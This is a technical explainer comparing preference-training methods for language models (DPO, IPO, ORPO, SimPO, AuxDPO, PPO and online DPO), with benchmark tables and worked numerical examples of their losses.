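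Some of the DPO baselines look weak. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with SFT and DPO, its outputs were impossible to evaluate. The Tülu 2 team had trained the same base model with both methods and had no such failure, so the settings may have caused the problem.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested the one-stage design with more careful tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. One-stage ORPO scored 14.8%. When they ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference term, the score rose to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. The odds ratio worked as well as DPO's reward, but combining SFT and preference training in one stage made the model considerably worse.

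ORPO saves computation. Each training step needs two forward passes, one for each response, whereas DPO needs four if the reference model runs alongside the policy. The saving is smaller if the program computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. Hong and colleagues also found that, in both models they checked, five answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after DPO.

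### Why DPO-trained models write longer answers

Tülu 2's answers became longer after DPO, and the training data is one likely cause. GPT-4 favours long answers, so the chosen responses in a dataset it has labelled are likely to be longer on average, and a model trained on them can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

DPO's implicit reward can amplify this because it is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by the same 0.05, a 200-token response gains 10 and a 100-token response gains 5. With β = 0.1, this raises the longer response's reward by 0.5 more than the shorter one's.

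This can make answers longer by lowering the probability of stopping. Suppose that a model gives the end marker a 1% probability at every position, and training lowers this to 0.5%. Each position where a response continues gains about 0.005 in log-probability. Both responses lose the same amount at the end marker, so that loss cancels in the margin. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the margin grows by about 0.5, even though the model has only learned to keep writing. The effect reverses when the rejected response is longer, so the overall result depends on the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation process is itself sensitive to length.

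A length penalty is one remedy. If RLHF's objective subtracts α from the reward for every token, the derivation of DPO gives the loss of the method in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The term $\alpha|y_w|$ penalises length even though it has a plus sign. It increases the margin when the chosen response is longer, so the loss treats part of the preference as already explained by length. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. The drawbacks are that α has to be tuned and that a large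 α would also penalise answers that are long for good reason.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

Meng and colleagues criticised DPO because its reward measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, while only the model's own probabilities determine what it writes. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

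Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses this average as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are in tokens, and β scales the reward. γ is a target margin, so a pair whose chosen response leads by γ in reward has the same loss as a tied pair would have without the margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. This β is far higher than in DPO because averages per token are much smaller than sums. Dividing by length is essential, since the model wrote longer and worse answers when they removed it.

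They compared the losses on several models. In the Mistral-Base setup, they ran SFT on Mistral 7B and then trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs, as Zephyr's team had. In the Mistral-Instruct setup, they started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, generated five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a ranking model to choose the best and worst. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions:

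| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| Length-regularised DPO | 17.4% | 8.0% | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

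SimPO beat the other methods in every column, although its MT-Bench scores were about the same as DPO's. The length penalty slightly raised DPO's score on the length-adjusted measure but lowered its Arena-Hard scores.

Meng and colleagues' best model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%, though its answers also became 17% longer. Not all of the gain is due to SimPO, because they labelled this model's training pairs with a stronger reward model and found that better labels improved results considerably.

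*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that leaving out the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. It also warns that SimPO gives the policy more freedom to drift or collapse and can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. In Meng and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence stayed low, which they attributed to a small learning rate, varied data and the model's resistance to forgetting. None of these is part of the loss, so a user with narrower data or a higher learning rate can't assume the divergence will stay low.

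### One preference pair under three losses

DPO, IPO and SimPO can give different results for the same pair of responses. In the following made-up example, the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, and training has already started.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 200 | 100 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −210 | −85 |
| Log-probability, policy | −200 | −90 |
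| Change | +10 | −5 |
| Policy's average per token | −1.00 | −0.90 |

The losses below use β = 0.1 for DPO, τ = 0.1 for IPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO:

| Method | Calculation | Loss at the start | Loss now | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 | widens the gap gently |
| IPO | 10 + 5 = 15, target 5 | 25 | 100 | narrows the gap |
| SimPO | 2 × (−1.00 + 0.90) − 1 = −1.2 | 1.62 | 1.46 | widens the gap strongly |

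DPO's loss is low because the policy has moved a long way in the right direction, and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. IPO's loss is high because the policy has moved three times as far as the target. SimPO's loss is also high because the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability per token than the chosen one. SimPO's loss does not measure how much the policy has improved since the start of training. The pair's weight under SimPO is 0.77.

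The disagreement between DPO and IPO depends on the settings. With τ = 1/30, IPO's target would be 15 and its loss would be zero. SimPO would rank the two responses in the wrong order even with γ = 0, because its score doesn't include the reference model. Length-regularised DPO with α = 0.01 would add 1 to DPO's margin and reduce the pair's weight to 0.08.

### Whether the choice of loss matters

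Each of these methods beat DPO in the paper that introduced it, but researchers often tune their own method more thoroughly than the ones they compare it with. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses using the same SFT stage, data and search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts, the differences between methods almost disappeared. With Llama 3.2 3B, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries, IPO 91.4%, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO's preference term 90.2%. These differences are well within the margin of error for 500 test posts.

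Differences did appear when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard:

| Loss | How it uses the two responses | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6% |
| DPO | compares them | 19.0% |
| IPO | compares them | 19.1% |
| SimPO | compares them | 21.5% |
| ORPO's preference term | compares them | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | scores each separately | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | mostly scores each separately | 15.2% |
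| NCA | scores each separately | 15.1% |
| ASFT | scores each separately | 13.5% |

All four losses that depend only on the difference between the responses did better than the four that also push each response towards a high or low score. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one separated their results the most, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The split was the same with Mistral 7B. Whether a response's score came from a reference model or from odds made no consistent difference.

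Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that scoring each response separately wastes some of the model's capacity. Training keeps raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one even when their order is already clear, which leaves less capacity for harder pairs. They expect the difference mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither approach does well on very hard ones. Their main comparison doesn't include KTO, which also scores each response separately. KTO's results on unpaired data are a reason to use it when no pairs exist, however it ranks on paired data.

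SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points in this test, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score. SimPO may therefore be slightly better, but its lead is much smaller than the 6.2 points that Meng and colleagues reported for Mistral-Base on the same benchmark. IPO's results changed even more. It scored 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base test, one of the lowest scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the same base model, also with UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and IPO scored 24.5%, the highest of all eight methods. The two teams' code may differ in other ways, but a ranking that reverses like this is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

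These results support Lambert's view that the starting model and the data matter more than the choice between DPO and its variants. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5% on Arena-Hard with its worst loss function, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.8% with its best. In Meng and colleagues' tests, moving from the Mistral-Base setup to Mistral-Instruct, which had a better starting model and newly generated preference pairs, raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 11.7 points. Replacing DPO with SimPO added 6.4 points in the Base setup and 5.3 in the Instruct setup.

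## DPO compared with reinforcement learning by PPO

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, so developers could choose whichever costs less to run. The PPO baselines of Rafailov and colleagues were too weak to properly test whether the two methods are equivalent in practice. When other groups tuned PPO more carefully, it beat DPO slightly on general tests and by a lot on programming.

### A response that nobody compared

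Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, start with a prompt that has three possible responses. The reference model gives two of them 50% each and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, between the two that the model does produce. If the policy gives the chosen response probability $a$ and the rejected one probability $b$, DPO's loss is

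$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, even if $a$ is small. The remaining probability can therefore go to the third response:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

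PPO can't reach the policy in the second row, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO has other solutions that RLHF rules out.

The second half of this result depends on the zero in the table. If the reference model gives the third response even a tiny probability, as a real language model would, any policy that minimises DPO's loss has an implicit reward that also minimises the reward model's loss. RLHF would find the same policy if its reward model happened to learn that reward. PPO can therefore also go wrong if the reward model badly overrates the third response.

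In practice, the methods may still find different solutions, because PPO's KL penalty rises if the policy starts to generate the third response. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23%, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model also gave some missing responses too high a reward, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

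### Dialogue and safety

PPO did modestly better than DPO when Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against the dataset's chosen replies, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

The gap between PPO and DPO was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%.

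Most of DPO's shortfall came from the starting model and the data. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised its safety rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. However, the pairs with two safe responses had taught the model to be helpful, and its helpfulness score fell sharply without them. The PPO model was safer and more helpful than this final DPO model.

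### Programming contests

The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in programming. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and at most ten of them could be run on the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4%, and the DPO model none. Much of the DPO model's output was meaningless code.

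DPO trained its model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO's model wrote its own programs and received a reward based on whether they passed the tests. Another version of DPO also used new programs that the researchers had checked with tests, but it solved only 3.2% of the problems, so access to test results doesn't explain the whole gap.

A fall from 15.2% to zero looks more like a breakdown in training than a normal difference between two methods. Likelihood displacement may have caused it, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can be very similar.

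PPO's advantage also depended on the size of the model. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% after SFT to 44.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly, from 30.0% to 29.4%. DPO on newly generated programs scored below SFT at both sizes.

### The PPO settings that mattered

Xu and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion with a standard PPO implementation. The next table shows their results as they added three changes to their basic version, one after another. The programming scores are the share of APPS problems solved by at least one of five programs, and the dialogue scores come from a reward model not used in training.

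| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Normalising the advantages rescales them within each batch to an average of zero and a constant spread, which keeps the size of the updates steady when the rewards vary a lot. Larger batches make each update depend less on a few lucky or unlucky programs. Basic PPO more than halved the SFT model's score on introductory problems, but PPO with these two changes improved it. The changes made little difference to dialogue, where basic PPO already worked well.

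The last change slowly updates the reference model to follow the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference model can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. Updating it also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model. The best PPO results therefore come from optimising a different objective from DPO's, and some of PPO's lead comes from the policy's extra freedom to move away from the original model.

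### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. They started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 and measured the effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Their overall score averages the results in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety.

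In the first experiments, DPO models trained on 14 different preference datasets had overall scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for SFT alone. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which worked slightly better with its separate ratings averaged than with its single overall score. The quality of the responses mattered surprisingly little. Pairs written by strong, middling and weak models gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so GPT-4's choice between the responses seems to have mattered more than which models wrote them.

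The researchers then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI rankings) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But changing the data had a larger effect. Switching from StackExchange to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 4.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2.

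The differences on individual skills were larger than the average difference. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's models were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may explain the improvement in reasoning. PPO was also 2.3 points better on safety, but nearly all of that came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO training had made the model much less safe. PPO was slightly worse than DPO on safety with three of the other four datasets.

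A better reward model improved PPO's results less than expected. The researchers compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters by having each choose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. The smaller one raised the average score on these tests by 5.8 points and the larger one by 10.3. But after PPO training, the overall score was 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger. Most of this 0.6-point difference came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The policy apparently learned little from the larger reward model's ability to pick better responses.

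PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses, which DPO can't do. With prompts from the mathematics test's training set and the larger reward model, PPO reached 62% accuracy on the test, compared with 46% after SFT. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to a general mixture did not improve the overall score.

The same ranking held for Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But when the researchers combined the larger reward model with the mixed prompts, PPO's score dropped to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

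### When the policy cannot express the true reward

One possible reason for the gap is that, as Gopalan and colleagues argue, real language models usually can't express the true reward as an implicit reward. DPO then picks the closest reward that the policy can express, and how often people compared each pair determines what counts as close. With $n_{y,y'}$ comparisons between responses $y$ and $y'$, it minimises

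$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big]$$

Here $p^*$ is the true chance that people prefer $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the chance predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. If the policy can match every $p^*$, the sum is zero and the weights $n_{y,y'}$ don't matter. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and DPO prioritises fitting the frequently compared pairs over the others.

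A small example shows how badly this can go. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. Apart from a shared constant, which cancels in comparisons, the implicit rewards are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C.

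Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's true reward is 1 point higher than C's, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 10, this makes θ about 0.1. A now has a probability of 36.7% and B has 30.1%, so the second-best response has become more likely than the best one. The expected reward has fallen to 1.97. People comparing A with B would usually choose B, but there are too few such comparisons to affect the result.

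The outcome depends entirely on which pairs people compared:

| Data or method | θ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, nearly all A against C | 0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, nearly all A against B | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| DPO, nearly all B against C | −0.20 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 2.07 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each | −0.04 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
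| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

The third row has the highest reward, but at this β, RLHF's penalty for moving that far from the reference model outweighs the extra reward. With an accurate reward model, RLHF can never produce a policy with a lower expected reward than the reference model, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and carries no penalty.

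The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so noisy labels and a shortage of data don't cause these failures. The reference model also gives every response a substantial probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, but the failure in this example is worse when β is small. With β = 0.1 and nearly all comparisons between A and C, θ would be about 10, and the DPO policy would choose A more than 99.99% of the time, whereas RLHF would choose B almost every time.

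*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) had already included a related example, in which DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this example relies on an unusually symmetrical reward.

The effect of misspecification on real language models is less clear. They can't express every possible reward, but a model with 8 billion parameters can probably fit the 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback without trading one pair off against another. In that case, how the model generalises to new responses would matter more than which pairs were most common.

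### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy is unable to express. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big\|^2$$

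Without the second term, the δ values could fit all the preferences by themselves, leaving the policy unchanged. For policies close to the reference model, the best direction for RLHF to move the policy depends on the average of each response's reward multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The second term pushes the same average, with δ in place of the reward, towards zero. The δ values can then absorb only differences in reward that would not have affected RLHF's policy.

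In the example, the gradient of the log-probability at the start is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The average is zero when A and B have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, plus δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. An implicit reward of −0.5 for A means θ = −0.05, which is close to RLHF's answer. The model now fits every comparison exactly, so it no longer matters which pair is most common.

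The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They also measured how often three models ranked the better response higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them.

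These large improvements show that AuxDPO can be better than DPO, but the experiments don't include PPO, so they don't show that AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF. The extra numbers may also help for a different reason, by reducing the influence of pairs that are mislabelled or hard to fit.

### How a reward model can help without new information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin with the argument that RLHF can only lose information by first training a reward model. The reward model learns about human preferences only from the preference pairs, and its scores for new responses add no new human judgements. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, however few pairs there are, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and both stages of RLHF find the exact optimum.

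They then tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. To rule out differences between optimisers, they used DPO's loss for every model instead of comparing DPO with PPO. They trained one model on the original pairs. For the other, a reward model trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO then trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher on both the full dataset and part of it.

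Several common explanations did not fit the results:

- A better KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, because both sides used the same form of regularisation.
- The number of training examples doesn't seem to be the reason either. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more than policies from varied data. But new summaries still improved the DPO model when all the original pairs came from a single SFT model.

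Reward models did predict preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, even on pairs similar to the training data.

To explain this advantage, Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A model can judge a route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing such a route requires choosing the right direction at every point. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to satisfy it. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

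DPO still has to do the harder task of learning a policy, even though that policy also serves as its reward model. Its implicit reward is a sum of terms that depend on each token's probability, and to get those probabilities right, the model must account for how the rest of the response might continue. An implicit reward can be computed from a policy with simple arithmetic, but going the other way requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

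If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they asked for summaries of only two words, which need little planning. New summaries then improved the DPO model's win rate by only about 1 point. Second, they replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary matches the wording of one written by a person. A judge would need to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. In this test, new summaries brought no improvement. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

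Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. The reward model had no access to the human summaries used for ROUGE-L, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. With two-word summaries, the 25 new attempts may have been so alike that the model learned very little from the best and worst. In a more direct test, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as ones the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed fairly simple. However, the evidence covers only one type of task and fairly small models.

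The explanations from Gopalan and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues are compatible because they cover different policies. Gopalan and colleagues consider policies that can't express the true reward, so their explanation would apply even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues consider policies that could express it but would need more comparisons to learn it, so their explanation implies that the gap will eventually close as the dataset grows.

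### The case for DPO

The strongest argument for DPO is that it trains much faster than PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback in nine hours with DPO. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating them in larger batches cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours, but the score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

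The standard PPO setup scored 61.7 in this test and 62.2 in the main comparison. That half-point difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as PPO's average lead of 0.7 over DPO. PPO's lead is consistent across the five datasets, so it is probably real, but a developer might gain more by using the extra computing time to improve the preference data.

Poor tuning of either method can also create or hide a gap between them. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, basic PPO scored 18.0% on introductory programming problems, and a comparison using only that version would have favoured SFT over PPO. Some DPO baselines have also been weak. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and obtained much higher scores than earlier papers had reported, mainly by lowering the learning rate. Training on new summaries still beat it, even without PPO, so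 at least part of the benefit that researchers attribute to PPO may come from learning on new responses.

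## DPO on the model's own new answers, for chat and for mathematics

Swamy and colleagues improved a summariser by running DPO on newly written summaries. Many researchers now repeat this process in a loop, keeping DPO's loss and changing only the source of the pairs:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, another language model or a program that checks final answers scores them.
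3. A better answer and a worse one to the same prompt form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
5. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset before it writes new answers, as in Meta's training rounds for Llama 3. In online DPO, it writes new answers at every training step. In semi-online DPO, the updated policy writes new answers every few steps.

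The loop can correct mistakes that a fixed dataset misses. In the earlier example with three possible answers, data that compared only A and B allowed a policy to give the worst answer, C, 90% of the time. If that policy writes eight new answers, there is a 57% chance that they include both C and something better. The judge then rejects C, and DPO makes it less likely. But a policy that always answered C would produce no useful pairs, so the loop needs some variety in the policy's answers.

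Many versions of the loop also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which weakens the KL penalty. Each ideal round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
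|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 58.7% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 92.2% | 0.2% |

Three rounds with β = 1 give the same policy as one round with β = 1/3. The penalty limits the change in each round but not the total, so a judge's mistakes can build up over several rounds.

### When new answers help most

Training on new answers would not obviously help, because the reward model that scores them adds no new human judgements. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit depends on whether the starting model already tends to write good answers.

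They tested this with artificial rewards based on length. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best answers. In another, the ideal length was 203 tokens, the average in the data, so the starting model was already close. The researchers ran PPO with different numbers of answers per batch. With larger batches, more of the updates used answers from an outdated policy.

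The model learned faster and performed better with fresh answers when short answers were best, but fresh answers made little difference when the ideal length was 203 tokens. Their advantage was even larger when the researchers skewed the preference data towards lengths the starting model seldom produced.

Distance from the starting model matters because it changes how often good answers appear in the training pairs. If a good answer has a probability of 1%, eight attempts will include it about 8% of the time. Once training has raised its probability to 10%, eight attempts will include it about 57% of the time, so pairs from the updated policy will contain it much more often than pairs from the starting model.

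Tajwar and colleagues also tried online DPO on the length tasks. It learned faster than offline DPO, PPO and online methods that only imitate good answers, and reached better results when the ideal answers were far from the starting model's. They suggest that sampling new answers lets the model explore more of the possible answers, while making rejected answers less likely gives a stronger learning signal. They caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO.

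### Five explanations for the online advantage

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four datasets, including Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled all the pairs in place of human judges.

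The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge new answers. They compared the policies' win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training did better on all four datasets, although its lead in peak performance was small on two of them. The researchers had tried many more settings for offline training, so lack of tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

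They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of answers | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The original answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than SFT |
| The separate preference model ranks answers more accurately | Compare policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | Little relationship |
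| A loss that compares two answers suits offline data badly | Imitate the better answer instead | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy goes through the same sequence of updates. Shuffling the same pairs removes most of the benefit. A pair therefore helps most when the policy is likely to write similar answers at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest policy.

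The failure of the second explanation is more surprising, since the final online policy wrote much better answers than the SFT model. But its answers were unlike those of the policy being trained. In further tests, offline training worked better if at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that lowering the probability of unlikely answers mostly raises the probability of whatever the policy already favours.

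A policy that ranks answers more accurately does not necessarily write better ones. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked them no better than chance but wrote better answers. Online training keeps changing the pairs, so the policy has little time to learn to rank any one set.

These results come from small models, and another model judged their answers. Tang and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence instead of equal compute, which favours online training because it ignores the extra compute needed to generate answers.

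### Using a language model as the judge

People can't compare new answers at every training step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge instead. At each step, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge chooses one, and the policy trains on the resulting pair. This removes the need to train a reward model first.

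The same procedure works with the losses of DPO, IPO or SLiC. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* presents online DPO as differing from the original method only in the source of the two answers. The gradient is computed as if the answers were fixed data, even though the policy generated them.

Human evaluators preferred the results to those of offline methods and RLHF on several tasks. Guo and colleagues could also change what the policy learned by rewriting the judge's instructions. With a fixed dataset, a similar change would require new labels. However, an error in the instructions or in the judge's preferences affects every new pair.

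A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one of them is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses scores from the judge, which agreed with human judgements more often than its direct choices did. The method still trains the policy on its own new answers, but instead of comparing pairs as DPO does, it uses the scores to decide how strongly the policy should imitate each answer. In tests with GPT-4-Turbo and MT-Bench, it beat training on the judge's choices.

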